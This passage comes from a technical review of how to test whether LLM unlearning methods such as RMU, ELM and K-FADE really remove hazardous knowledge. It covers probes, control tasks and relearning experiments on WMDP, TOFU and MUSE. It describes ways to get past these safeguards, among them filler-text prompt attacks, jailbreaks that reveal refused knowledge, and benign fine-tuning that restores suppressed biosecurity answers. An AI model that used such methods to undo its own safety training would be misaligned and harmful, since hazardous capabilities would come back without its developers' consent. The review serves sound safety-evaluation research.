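Fine-tuning tests this more directly. After the unlearned model was trained on 400 examples of ordinary instructions, attacks on it succeeded about 40% of the time. The paper concludes that the harmful capabilities were suppressed rather than fully erased. Although the harmful prompts had been far from the retained domain on the map, the model still had much of what it needed to answer them.

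### Unfamiliar inputs as the comparison group

A more informative test would compare the forgotten material with material the model never learned. Benign inputs are a poor substitute because the model knows a great deal about most of them. If it has forgotten a fact, its representation of a question about that fact should resemble its representations of other questions it cannot answer, rather than that of a gardening question it answers easily.

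TOFU's invented authors would suit such a test. An evaluator could compare a model's hidden states on questions about three sets of authors: those retained, those targeted for unlearning, and new ones invented in the same way but never used in training. The questions would share a style and subject, so the groups would differ mainly in what the model had learned. The hidden states for the targeted authors should resemble those for the retained authors before unlearning, and those for the new authors after successful removal. RMU would probably put them in a separate region, which would count against RMU having removed the knowledge. Suppression in the last few layers would leave the earlier layers' hidden states for the targeted authors close to those for the retained authors.

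An invented pathogen is an imperfect match for a real one because its name is unfamiliar, whereas a model can know a real pathogen from the news and still lack the dangerous details. A better comparison is a question on a familiar subject whose answer the model doesn't know. WMDP contains many of these. Zephyr originally scored 65.5% on the biology questions, and if it guessed at random whenever it didn't know the answer, it knew about 54% of them. The other 46% have the same format and subject matter, and an evaluator with access to the original model could identify many of them by reordering the options and checking whether the model's answer changed.

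These questions can't be the only comparison, because RMU moves the representations of all text on the subject to the same region. Known and unknown questions would then look alike whether or not the model had forgotten anything. An evaluator would also need difficult questions from neighbouring parts of biology that unlearning was supposed to leave alone. A model that had lost only the hazardous facts should process the forgotten questions much as it processes these neighbouring ones.

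Even this comparison can be misleading if the developer has trained the model to produce the similarity. Dang and colleagues describe an existing proposal to use questions about fictitious entities as the target for unlearning, so that the model stays coherent but behaves as though it cannot answer. Such training would directly move the hidden states for hazardous questions toward those for unfamiliar ones, and the two could match while the facts remained in the weights.

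## Probes that try to read the answer from hidden states

Comparing groups of hidden states shows whether a model represents hazardous questions like other questions, but not whether those hidden states contain the answers. A probe tests for the answers directly. An evaluator freezes the unlearned model's weights, runs it on a set of questions, and records the hidden state $h$ at one layer, usually at the last token of the question. For questions with four options, a linear probe converts each hidden state into four probabilities:

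$$p=\mathrm{softmax}(Ah+b)$$

Training adjusts the matrix $A$ and the vector $b$ to make the correct option more probable. The evaluator then measures the probe's accuracy on questions left out of its training, and repeats the procedure at every layer.

A probe's accuracy on its training questions is no evidence that the hidden states contain the answers. A hidden state in Zephyr-7B has 4,096 coordinates, and a linear probe can normally fit any labels to as many as 4,097 points in that space. A probe trained on a thousand questions could therefore score 100% on them even if the labels were random.

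If a probe does well on new questions, and neither guessing nor the probe's own training explains the result, the hidden states must contain information about the answers. A probe can fail even when they do, because it had too few training examples, was too simple, or was applied to the wrong token. It may also fail because the prompt didn't draw out the knowledge, or because the unlearned model no longer computes the answer although its weights would still allow it. A single failure therefore can't show that every other probe would fail.

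### Early results in opposite directions

Li and colleagues trained linear probes on half of WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions and tested them on the other half. The probes performed near chance with both RMU and the earlier version of the method.

Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, got the opposite result with a different model. They tested "Who's Harry Potter", a version of Llama-2-7B-Chat that its developers trained on text from the Harry Potter books with the details replaced by generic content. It scored 77% lower than the original model on the developers' own measure, which grades how a model continues Harry Potter passages. Lynch and colleagues wrote trivia questions with two possible answers and trained linear probes on them. On the easy questions, the probes were as accurate on the unlearned model as on the original.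 Results were similar with contrastive probes, which are trained without the correct answers and look for a direction that separates the two possible answers to each question.

These probes added little to what the model's answers had already shown. The unlearned model did better than the original on short-answer trivia, and only slightly worse when it had to choose between two answers. The unlearning had mostly changed how the model continued stories. Lynch and colleagues had no comparison model trained without the books, so nobody knows how many of the easy questions such a model could answer from their wording.

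### Comparing outputs, token scores and probes

In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025), Jang, Hossain and colleagues asked models treated with eight unlearning methods the same biology questions. They reworded the questions as poems and dialogues, translated them, removed technical terms, and put irrelevant filler text in front of them. They examined the text each model wrote and the scores it gave to the tokens A, B, C and D. For two of the methods, they also reported linear probes.

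After treatment with RMU, Zephyr-7B gave a valid letter for only 37% of the standard questions, and 39% of those answers were correct. On the other questions, the option with the highest token score was correct 25% of the time, which is chance. Across all the questions, the correct option had the highest token score 30% of the time, and no rewording raised this above 35%. The probes found nothing meaningful in the hidden states at any layer.

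The 39% may not reflect surviving hazardous knowledge, because the questions the model still answered with a proper letter may have been easier. But the 30% shows how a probe can miss information. The model's output matrix has one row for each of the four letters, and together these rows act as a linear probe on the final hidden state. If a newly trained probe scores 25% at that layer, it has missed information that a linear rule can read.

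ELM (Erasure of Language Memory) answered 94% of the questions with a valid letter, and about 30% of those answers were correct. Putting a meaningless Hindi passage before the English question raised accuracy to 57.3%, compared with 66.5% for the original Zephyr. English or Latin filler raised it only to about 39%, and translating the question itself into Hindi didn't raise it at all. With the Hindi filler, the token scores gave the same accuracy as the written answers, and probes could also read the answers from the hidden states.

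ELM had therefore suppressed the knowledge without removing it. It behaves rather like the gate described earlier, which blocks an answer only when it detects the question. A probe result applies only to the prompts that produced the hidden states, so an evaluator who used only the standard wording could have wrongly concluded that ELM had removed the knowledge.

Jang and colleagues describe RMU as robust, along with TAR, which was designed to resist later tampering. Their claim about TAR is based on the prompt attacks, since they report probe results only for RMU and ELM. TAR also reduced the model's general ability. Versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct treated with TAR scored 47% and 50% on a short form of MMLU, while a version treated with PB&J, another of the eight methods, scored 61%. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that lost ability may explain part of this robustness.

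Calling RMU's effect "knowledge removal", as they do, overstates it, because edits that teach a model no biology can raise its biology score again. Subtracting RMU's added directions from Zephyr's hidden states, as described earlier, brought back most of the lost score. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) reports that Łucki and colleagues got a stronger result with a similar edit, which raised an unlearned model's accuracy on WMDP biology to 64.7%, compared with 64.4% before unlearning.

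The failed probes are compatible with the successful edits, because the vector RMU adds can stop the later layers from computing an answer that a probe could detect.

### Training a decoder at every layer

Reisizadeh and colleagues argue that multiple-choice probes are too narrow, because a model can fail such a test just by misranking a few tokens at one position. They instead trained a probe at each layer to write out the answer in words.

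The probe at layer $\ell$ is a decoder $W^{(\ell)}$ that starts as a copy of the unlearned model's own decoder. The rest of the model stays frozen. Training minimises

$$-\log p(a_1\mid h_1)-\log p(a_2\mid h_2)-\dots-\log p(a_n\mid h_n)$$

averaged over the training questions. Here $a_1,\dots,a_n$ are the tokens of the correct answer, $h_i$ is the hidden state at layer $\ell$ once the model has read the question and the answer's first $i-1$ tokens, and $p$ is the probability that the decoder assigns. The decoder trains on 80% of the forget questions, and Reisizadeh and colleagues test it on the other 20%.

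| Benchmark | Model | Task for the decoder | How they score it |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Answer 400 questions about 20 invented authors | Whether the answer implies the true one |
| MUSE, news | Llama-2-7B | Continue 100 articles and answer 100 questions | Overlap with the true text; share of the answer's keywords |
| WMDP, biology | Zephyr-7B | Answer the questions without seeing the options | A language model's grade from 1 to 4 |

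On TOFU, almost all the unlearned models revealed more through the decoders than in their own output. On MUSE, decoders at several layers recovered much of the articles' wording, and decoders in the final layers answered more of the questions than the models did. On WMDP, three methods had output scores close to zero, but decoders still recovered substantial hazardous content.

In earlier multiple-choice tests on WMDP, RMU reduced accuracy to 31.2%, compared with 42.5% for NPO and 41.6% for SimNPO, a simplified form of NPO. But the decoders recovered substantially more WMDP knowledge from the RMU model than from the other two.

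### Why RMU passes one test and fails the other

Reisizadeh and colleagues describe the new probe's decoder as a matrix that turns a hidden state into token scores, so the probe is as linear as the four-way probe and gains no extra power from nonlinearity. The tests differ in the output they require and how they score it.

A four-way probe predicts one letter from a single hidden state, while a decoder gets a new hidden state for every token it writes. Each correct word becomes part of the input and may help the model compute the next one. The grader can also give partial credit for a written answer that is roughly right, but not for a wrong letter. RMU could therefore destroy the information about which letter is correct and still leave enough information about the subject for a passable written answer.

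The question format may also matter. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) argues that evaluators should add open-ended questions to multiple-choice tests, because multiple choice cannot fully measure the success of methods that train a model to refuse.

Another explanation requires no surviving knowledge. Most of the WMDP questions are in the decoder's training set, so it was trained on hundreds of answers about pathogens and laboratory methods. It could learn which terms usually appear in such answers and get partial credit for plausible guesses. Comparing the decoder with a linear probe trained on the same model and questions would help separate these explanations, but Reisizadeh and colleagues rely on Li and colleagues' earlier experiment for the linear result.

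The generative probe has been presented as strictly stronger than a classification probe, but it is better seen as a different test than as a replacement for the linear one. Recognising a right answer is often easier than producing one, so some hidden states could contain enough information to choose among four options but too little to write the answer unaided.

### How far the outputs were suppressed

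Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that existing methods hide knowledge at the output while keeping it in the hidden states, as their theorem allows. That conclusion requires the knowledge to be gone from the outputs, but on MUSE only part of it was.

| Method | Verbatim recall | Knowledge score |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 56.3 | 63.7 |
| GradDiff (gradient ascent plus retain-set training) | 22.5 | 53.4 |
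| SimNPO | 13.9 | 47.1 |
| SAM (NPO with a defence against relearning) | 0.0 | 42.3 |
| NPO | 0.3 | 41.3 |
| SURE (meant to survive compression of the weights) | 0.0 | 38.7 |

The knowledge scores fell by between a sixth and two-fifths. The models' outputs still contained many of the answers, so a decoder that scores higher than these outputs doesn't show that everything it found was missing from them. Verbatim recall is closer to the pattern that Reisizadeh and colleagues describe, but only for three of the five methods. Any fluent continuation of a news story shares some words with the real one, so even a model that was never trained on the article would score above zero. GradDiff's 22.5 may include a good deal of this accidental overlap.

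On TOFU, the original model's answer implied the true one only 26.7% of the time. NPO reduced this to 18.6%, RMU to 17.4% and SimNPO to 15.6%, so all three methods again left more than half of the original score.

Reisizadeh and colleagues also sampled many answers to each question and estimated how good the best of 64 would be. On TOFU, the original model scored 84.3 and the RMU model 96.7. Unlearning is unlikely to have added knowledge about TOFU's fictional authors, so this measure probably also rewards varied guessing. A model not trained on these authors would also make some lucky guesses in 64 attempts, and its score would provide a baseline for how much guessing contributes.

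### The missing reference model

Reisizadeh and colleagues trained decoders on the original and unlearned models, but they don't report a decoder trained on a model that never saw the forget set. Without that comparison, the difference between a decoder's score and the model's output can't be attributed to retained knowledge.

At the final layer, training a new decoder amounts to fine-tuning the model's output matrix with everything else frozen. For Llama-2-7B, that matrix has 131 million entries, and training the MUSE decoder adjusts them using about 80 questions. The decoder might learn what kind of answer the benchmark requires, or undo damage that unlearning did to how the model answers. Either could raise the decoder's score above the model's own without recovering any forgotten facts.

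The training questions may also reveal answers to the test questions. TOFU has 20 questions about each author, so a random split would put about 16 of them in the training set. A decoder that had learned an author's home city and genre from those could make a good guess at the answers to the remaining four. Reisizadeh and colleagues do not say whether they kept all of an author's questions in the same set.

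Small test sets add to the uncertainty. An 80/20 split leaves 80 test questions for TOFU and 20 for the MUSE knowledge task. If each MUSE answer is scored as right or wrong, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 11 percentage points. The best of 32 layers would then often score well by chance, although a difference that persists across many layers is more convincing.

The decoders may still have found retained knowledge. They recovered the correct year for Paul O'Grady's party from three different unlearned models, and general knowledge is a poor guide to such an arbitrary detail. But two of the three benchmarks allowed a comparison with a reference model that was never trained on the data to be forgotten. For TOFU, fine-tuning the same base model on only the retained authors would have produced one, and MUSE's own evaluation already compares unlearned models with a retrained one.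 If decoders had scored much lower on these reference models than on the unlearned ones, the case for retained knowledge would be much stronger.

### What probes find in networks that never learned a class

Experiments on image classifiers show how much a reference can matter. In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) applied six unlearning algorithms to networks trained on three sets of labelled photographs. They then froze each network and trained a new linear classifier on its last-layer hidden states, using images from every class, including the forgotten ones. For comparison, they did the same with networks that had never seen those classes.

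The first column below gives each network's own accuracy on one forgotten class of CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. The other columns give the probe's accuracy on forgotten classes.

| Network | Output, CIFAR-10 (1 class) | Probe, CIFAR-10 (1 class) | Probe, CIFAR-100 (1 class) | Probe, Tiny-ImageNet (20 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 94.0% | 75.0% | 66.1% |
| Never trained on the class | 0.0% | 77.4% | 85.2% | 30.4% |
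| Random labels | 0.0% | 92.5% | 79.0% | 57.8% |
| SalUn | 0.0% | 92.6% | 77.8% | 56.5% |
| SCRUB | 0.0% | 74.8% | 72.4% | 56.9% |
| NegGrad+ | 0.0% | 67.1% | 67.2% | 54.7% |

On CIFAR-10, SCRUB's score of 74.8% is not clear proof of retained knowledge, because a network with no such knowledge scores 77.4%. Gao and colleagues attribute this to transfer. A network has to learn about shapes, edges and textures to tell cars from birds, and the new classifier can use the same features to recognise an aeroplane.

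A simple way to use the reference is to ask how much of the gap between it and the original network remains after unlearning:

$$s=\frac{a_{\text{unlearned}}-a_{\text{reference}}}{a_{\text{original}}-a_{\text{reference}}}$$

Here $a$ is probe accuracy on the forgotten classes. A score of 1 means the probe is as accurate as before unlearning, and 0 means it is no more accurate than on the reference. On CIFAR-10, SalUn scores 0.91 and SCRUB −0.15. On Tiny-ImageNet, where the probe is much less accurate on a network trained without the classes, the four methods in the table score between 0.68 and 0.77, so their networks evidently kept a lot of information about the forgotten classes. On CIFAR-100, the probe is more accurate on the reference than on the original, so it can't detect the knowledge and a score would be meaningless.

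A cruder probe was more informative on CIFAR-10. It computes the average hidden state of each class and assigns an image to the nearest average. It recognised the forgotten class 94% of the time in both the original network and the SalUn network, but only 47% of the time in the reference. That 47-point gap between SalUn and the reference compares with about 15 points for the linear probe. More flexible probes can make better use of transferred features, which can make the comparison less clear.

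SCRUB comes close to the reference on the CIFAR-10 probe, but its low CKA scores in Yong and colleagues' experiments suggest that the hidden states may still differ.

### Forgetting in the last layer only

Gao and colleagues also reran several of the unlearning methods, letting them change only the final classifier. The hidden states were therefore exactly those of the original network, so the forgotten information was certainly still in them. On CIFAR-10, SalUn still brought accuracy on the forgotten class to 0% and kept it at 93.4% on the others, slightly higher than when it could change the whole network.

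The last layer gives each class $k$ a score based on the dot product of a weight vector $w_k$ and the hidden state. By the end of training, the hidden states for a class usually cluster around their average, $\mu_k$, and $w_k$ points in the same direction. Gao and colleagues prove that if these averages stay fixed and form a regular, evenly spaced arrangement, a gradient-ascent method called NegGrad changes the forgotten class's weights to

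$$w_k=-(1-\gamma)\,\mu_k,\qquad 0<\gamma<1$$

The weight vector now points directly away from images of its own class, so the network never chooses that class for them. A new classifier can reverse the vector.

They want unlearning to reduce probe accuracy, and count it as an improvement when accuracy falls below that of a network never trained on the forgotten data. But a network that is worse at recognising aeroplanes than one that never saw them has also lost some of its general features.

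Transfer probably affects language benchmarks to different degrees. Some WMDP answers follow from ordinary biology, so a probe may do well on a model that was never trained on the hazardous papers. The date of an obscure party is much harder to infer. The writers in TOFU are fictional, but GPT-4 generated their biographies, and a name may hint at a birthplace or genre. A reference would show how much a probe can get from such clues.

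### Control tasks

A probe can also score well because it has learned the task from its own training data. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this by giving probes a second task that the model could not have learned.

The main task was to label each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb or one of 43 other categories, using hidden states from a language model called ELMo. In the control task, every distinct word had a random category that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these labels only by identifying the word and memorising its category. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the main task minus its accuracy on the control task.

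| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The two larger probes perform equally well on the real task, but the nonlinear one can memorise nearly any labelling of the words. Its score of 97.3% is therefore much weaker evidence of what ELMo had learned. Dropout, the most popular way to limit such probes, did not reliably help.

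Layers can differ in the same way. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). This may simply be because word identity is easier to read from the first layer.

Control tasks assume that a probe's success on random labels comes from the probe alone, but a representation that makes words easy to identify also helps. If the probe alone were responsible, it should be able to learn the random labels from any representation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found this problem in practice. Its prompt-based probe scored 74.5% on a control task, which would make it the least selective of the probes compared, although the paper's other tests had pointed to the opposite conclusion.

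Controls for factual questions need a different design. Hewitt and Liang's control works because the same words appear in training and testing. If every question is about a separate fact, random answers to the training questions can't help the probe predict the test answers, so it scores at chance on the control however much it has memorised. TOFU allows a better control, in which an evaluator could give each author a random birthplace that the model never learned, train the decoder on some questions that mention it, and test it on others. Any success would come from what the decoder learned about an author during training.

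*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts control tasks to test for a known shortcut. Its probes predict whether a hidden state taken from a model's step-by-step reasoning will help the model answer directly. Early positions help more often than late ones, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control. In an unlearning study, the equivalent control would shuffle the answers among questions of the same type, such as those asking for a year. A probe that does no better with the real answers than with the shuffled ones has learned only what answers of that type look like.

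### Knowledge that a model refuses to give

An evaluator should also check that a probe can find knowledge known to be present. Models trained to refuse provide a test case, because a jailbreak can get them to say what they normally withhold. In *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025) asked three chat models with two to nine billion parameters for numbers that the models usually refuse to give, such as the average IQ of a country's population or the rate of substance abuse in an occupation. The aim was to predict what each model would say once jailbroken, whether or not it was true.

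They then gave the model the harmless prompt "This document describes", followed by the name of a country or occupation, and recorded the last hidden state at each layer. A linear probe predicted the jailbroken answer from that state alone. For countries' average IQ, the correlation between the predicted and actual answers exceeded 0.8 in all three models. For the largest model, Gemma-2-9B, correlations were around 0.7 for most questions and above 0.9 for some.

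Probes trained on the base models, which had not been trained to refuse, sometimes worked on the chat versions too. This suggests that refusal training left the relevant directions largely in place. The probe's predictions also correlated above 0.7 with rankings from a different task, in which jailbroken models compared pairs of occupations by IQ or by the proportion of women.

A probe can fail even when the model has an answer. The probes worked much less well for political figures and invented names than for countries and occupations, although jailbreaks had produced the answers that the probes were meant to predict. Shrivastava and Holtzman suggest that those answers may vary too much between prompts or that the models may not represent them linearly.

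Successful transfer is also hard to interpret here, because a probe might predict a model's claim about a country's IQ from features that represent the country's wealth or region, even if the model stores no such number. The correlations are somewhat inflated, because each comes from the layer that did best on the test data. Refusal training appears to leave most hidden states unchanged, while RMU is designed to distort them, so a probe that recovers answers after refusal training may still fail after RMU.

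### Designing a sound probe study

The training and test questions should cover different facts. For TOFU, all the questions about an author should be on the same side of the split, and for MUSE, all the questions about an article should be. The evaluator should use a third set of questions to choose the best layer before looking at the test set. Repeating the experiment with different splits would show how much the score depends on chance.

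Researchers should also run the same probes on the original model and on several models never trained on the forget set. For WMDP, the closest substitute is to compare a filtered model, like those of O'Brien and colleagues, with its unfiltered counterpart. A probe is useful for judging whether a third model has forgotten only if it can distinguish these two. Their probe results then give a scale for the unlearned model, as in the formula for $s$, although the scale transfers poorly to a model of a different size or design.

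Researchers need more than one kind of probe because each can miss what another finds. A linear probe is easy to interpret but may fail on models unlearned with RMU. A generative decoder can recover partial answers but learns more from its own training. Researchers can also train a probe on the original model and apply it to the unlearned one. If it works without further training, the relevant directions must have survived, but failure doesn't show that they are gone, because they may only have moved.

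The prompts should vary as much as the probes, since Hindi filler made such a difference to ELM. Control tasks can then estimate how much of each score comes from memorised entities or predictable answers. If the unlearned model still matches the never-trained models under all these conditions, that is good evidence that its hidden states no longer reveal the answers to those questions. However, the knowledge may still be in the weights.

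## Fine-tuning that brings the knowledge back

In a relearning test, the evaluator briefly fine-tunes the unlearned model and asks the forgotten questions again. If the model now answers correctly, it may have retained the knowledge after unlearning, learned it from the new training data, or guessed. If the evaluator can rule out the new data and guessing, the test shows that the knowledge was still in the weights, even if an earlier probe failed to find it.

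*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) cites studies from the 1980s and 1990s in which networks regained forgotten associations after training on unrelated ones. Its own results suggest that a network quickly loses access to all its old facts together, and that each fact then erodes more slowly on its own. If so, a little training could restore the shared access and bring back facts that are not in the new training data.

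### What the training data can prove

The meaning of a recovery depends on what the evaluator trained the model on.

| Training data | What recovery would show | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The forgotten facts themselves | Little, unless the model relearns them much faster than a model that never had them | Fine-tuning may have taught the answers |
| Other facts from the forget set | The tested facts were still in the weights | The facts may overlap, so that one helps with another |
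| Related benign text | The tested facts were still in the weights, if the text neither states nor implies them | The text may supply background that improves guessing |
| Unrelated text | The tested facts were still in the weights, with the least risk that training taught them | Training may repair a damaged model or teach it the format of the test |

Most of Xu and colleagues' recoveries came from retraining on the forget set itself, which made them hard to interpret. But a failed attempt to recover knowledge is weaker evidence of forgetting when the training data are less related to the forgotten facts. A model that doesn't recover the knowledge after training on encyclopaedia articles may still recover it after training on a few documents about the forgotten subject.

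### Testing facts that nobody retrained

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) has the cleanest design. Deeb and Roger split the forgotten facts at random, fine-tuned the unlearned model on one part, and tested it only on the rest. They chose nearly independent facts, so that knowing some doesn't help in working out the others.

Their definition of removal imagines that a fact could have been different. Suppose the question is whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949, and call the answer $Y$. Training produces weights $\theta$, which depend on $Y$ if the model learns the fact, and unlearning turns them into $U(\theta)$. The fact is gone if

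$$I(U(\theta);Y)=0$$

In other words, nobody could tell from the unlearned weights which answer was true when the model was trained. This avoids the problem that made mutual information a poor measure for hidden states, where the question's text already determined the answer. Here the answer varies while the question stays the same, so only a model that has learned the answer carries information about it.

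Fine-tuning cannot create information that neither the weights nor the data contain. If $T$ is the set of facts used for retraining and $\theta'$ the weights afterwards, then

$$I(\theta';Y)\le I(U(\theta),T;Y)$$

If the unlearned weights and $T$ together reveal nothing about $Y$, the retrained model can only guess.

Deeb and Roger applied the test mainly to Llama 3 with eight billion parameters, using four sets of facts:

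- The years of major events in the twentieth century.
- MMLU questions, grouped into broad categories that share little. The model might retrain on chemistry, for example, and then face questions about business.
- WMDP questions, filtered to remove those that draw on the same information.
- Birth years of people with randomly generated names, which the model first had to learn through fine-tuning.

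They divided each set into five parts of 157 questions, retrained on four and tested on the fifth. The unlearning data were plain sentences, while the retraining and test data were multiple-choice questions. They compared three unlearning methods: RMU, gradient ascent combined with training on the retain set, and training the model on every wrong answer. For the main results, they tuned each method so that accuracy on the retain set fell by no more than 5%.

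They scored recovery as a ratio:

$$\text{recovery rate}=\frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after the same retraining}}$$

For the three sets of facts the model had learned in pretraining, the rate was at least 88% with every method. The rate slightly overstates recovery, because guessing alone gives 25% accuracy. If the original model scored 70% and the unlearned one 62%, the rate would be 89%, although the unlearned model would have regained only 82% of the original's margin above chance. Even so, most of the knowledge had clearly come back. Retraining restored high accuracy on the forgotten dates even when Deeb and Roger made unlearning with RMU so strong that the model's accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%.

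On the invented birthdays, RMU again had a high recovery rate, but this time the other two methods stayed below 35%. For this set, Deeb and Roger could also run a control by retraining a model that had never learned any of the birthdays. Its highest accuracy on the held-out ones was 31.2%. RMU's recovery on birthdays is therefore especially good evidence of suppression, since a model without the facts gained almost nothing from the same training. If the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, a model that had never learned them would have a recovery rate of just over 30%, so the other two methods left little knowledge that this test could detect.

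No such control exists for the dates, the MMLU questions or WMDP, because no comparable model lacks that knowledge. For these datasets, the conclusion depends on how well Deeb and Roger kept the facts independent. They suspect that knowledge from a late round of fine-tuning is relatively superficial and so easier to undo. If they are right, benchmarks such as TOFU, which teach a model invented facts shortly before unlearning, overestimate how well a method would work on knowledge from pretraining.

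They also checked that their test could find knowledge they knew to be present. They taught a model the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it reached 98% accuracy. Then they made it unlearn some of the birthdays by training only the second half, so the facts were still in the first half. Accuracy fell to 35% on the forgotten birthdays and was 82% on the retained ones. Retraining on some of the forgotten birthdays quickly raised accuracy on the other forgotten birthdays to 83%.

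### Recovery from harmless text

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) showed in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that an evaluator doesn't need any of the forgotten facts to bring the knowledge back. They used versions of Zephyr-7B treated with RMU, NPO and direct preference optimisation (DPO), an ordinary safety-training method that here taught the model to prefer a refusal to a hazardous answer. They fine-tuned each version on ten samples from the retain set, which covers general biology.

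They also used the logit lens, which applies a model's final decoder to the hidden states of earlier layers. The original model scored 64.4% on WMDP's biology questions.

| Method | Before fine-tuning | Logit lens, best layer | After ten retain-set samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 31.8% | 61.6% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 38.6% | 52.7% |
| DPO | 27.9% | 48.2% | 57.0% |

Of the three, RMU appeared to have removed the most knowledge when its hidden states were read with the logit lens, but it had the highest score after fine-tuning in the relearning test. An evaluator who relied on the logit lens would have picked the model whose knowledge was easiest to restore.

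Fine-tuning is very unlikely to have taught the RMU model these answers. The benchmark has 1,273 biology questions, so the rise from 29.9% to 61.6% means about 400 more correct answers. Ten samples of general biology could hardly contain that many specific facts. Fine-tuning on them also had little effect on general ability, lowering MMLU scores by less than two points. After fine-tuning on 1,000 retain-set samples, all three models recovered fully.

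Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) called this kind of attack "benign relearning" in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* and tested it on answers that a model has to write out. In one experiment, they used gradient ascent to make a small model, Phi-1.5, unlearn ten TOFU authors. They then fine-tuned it on questions about those authors, leaving out every question that mentioned a chosen book, such as *Le Petit Sultan*. When asked to complete a list of works by that book's author, the unlearned model wrote "Tensor Law", and the fine-tuned model wrote the correct title.

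They did the same with a version of Llama-2-7B that had unlearned the Harry Potter books, fine-tuning it on excerpts that contained neither "Hermione" nor "Granger". The model had identified the character who campaigns for house-elves as "Emily", but after fine-tuning it produced "Hermione Granger". They also checked that the fine-tuning text did not enable a model without the forgotten data to produce the missing names.

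When unlearning was light, these attacks recovered the missing name more than 70% of the time. Heavier unlearning made recovery harder. More fine-tuning didn't always help, and on TOFU the success rate fell after about 40 steps. Hu and colleagues also restored answers to WMDP questions by fine-tuning on paragraphs of general knowledge based on public articles, after checking that the paragraphs didn't directly answer any test question. This is weaker evidence of retained knowledge than recovering the missing names, because general background can help a model write a more relevant answer even if it has lost the specific fact.

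### Form matters more than topic

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* found that related text has less of an advantage in reviving a forgotten subject than the BLUR benchmark suggested. In BLUR, highly relevant text restored more than loosely relevant text, and filler restored the least. But BLUR trained for one pass through each dataset, so the larger datasets gave the model more training steps. When every dataset got the same number of steps and the score came from the best step, most of the advantage disappeared. For Harry Potter, "Lorem ipsum" filler worked about as well as text about the books.

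A controlled experiment on TOFU then separated topic from sentence form. The target questions gave an author's place and date of birth (Kuwait City was the birthplace in one) and asked for the author's full name. One fine-tuning set contained other questions about the same authors. Another asked for the full names of different authors, in almost the same words as the targets. Similarity in form was calculated by dividing the number of single-character edits needed to turn one sentence into the other by the length of the longer sentence, then subtracting the result from one. It averaged 0.45 for the questions about different authors and 0.23 for those about the same authors.

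Fine-tuning on questions about different authors consistently restored more knowledge than fine-tuning on questions about the same authors. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, questions about different authors brought back the forgotten names within a few updates, while questions about the same authors brought back none, even though they contain those names. For example, one asks where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born, and the model should answer the Kuwait City question with his name.

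A small training step shows how this can happen. If the model takes a step of size $\eta$ on a fine-tuning example $r$, its loss on a target question $x$ changes by approximately

$$\Delta\mathcal{L}(x)\approx-\eta\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(x)\cdot\nabla\mathcal{L}(r)$$

When the gradients for $r$ and $x$ point in similar directions, training on $r$ also lowers the loss on $x$, even though $r$ doesn't contain the answer. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, questions of the same form as the target questions had gradients much closer to theirs, and more similar hidden states. High similarity here helps predict which harmless text will bring the knowledge back, but it doesn't mean that the model has forgotten anything.

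Unlearning had suppressed the stock phrase "The full name of the author is" much more than the name after it. Training on other authors restored the phrase, and the model then gave the correct name. A model that had never learned the name could also relearn the phrase, but it would have no correct name to put after it. The experiment counted only exact full names as recovery.

*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes a related theory in which unlearning can change a model's outputs but leave intact the structure from its earlier training, and training on related text can then strengthen that structure. The theory covers only knowledge learned in fine-tuning, so it can't yet explain why WMDP knowledge returns.

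Unlearning many paraphrases of each question largely stopped this fine-tuning from bringing the names back. With the original wording, the names returned even after many steps of gradient ascent, but with paraphrases they didn't return once unlearning had run for 50 steps. The model also kept more of its other abilities. This doesn't show that the names are gone, because paraphrasing halved the similarity between the unlearning questions and the fine-tuning set that had worked before, and a more varied set might still bring them back.

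### Three methods, 200 steps

Newer unlearning methods have not solved the problem. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (McKinney, Thudi and colleagues, 2026) introduced K-FADE, which looks for the change in weights that makes the forget set less probable with the least effect on the model's other outputs. It lowered Zephyr-7B's score on WMDP's biology questions from 64.3% to 30.1%. RMU and ELM reached similar scores, but K-FADE changed the model's answers to ordinary instructions less than either did.

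McKinney and colleagues then fine-tuned all three unlearned models on Wikipedia text, on harmless biology papers, and on a small part of the forget set. After 200 steps, the models had regained nearly all their lost performance. Wikipedia text alone restored the RMU and ELM models to the original score. K-FADE resisted Wikipedia text better, but not text on related subjects, so testing it only with Wikipedia text would have overstated its resistance to fine-tuning.

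The unlearning change can be added again after fine-tuning:

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta_{\text{fine-tuned}}+\left(\theta_{\text{unlearned}}-\theta_{\text{original}}\right)$$

This lowered WMDP scores again, even in models that had been fine-tuned on the forget set, and it worked best with K-FADE. A company that lets customers fine-tune its model could therefore restore the protection cheaply, if it keeps control of the weights. The result also suggests that the change suppresses knowledge that is still in the model.

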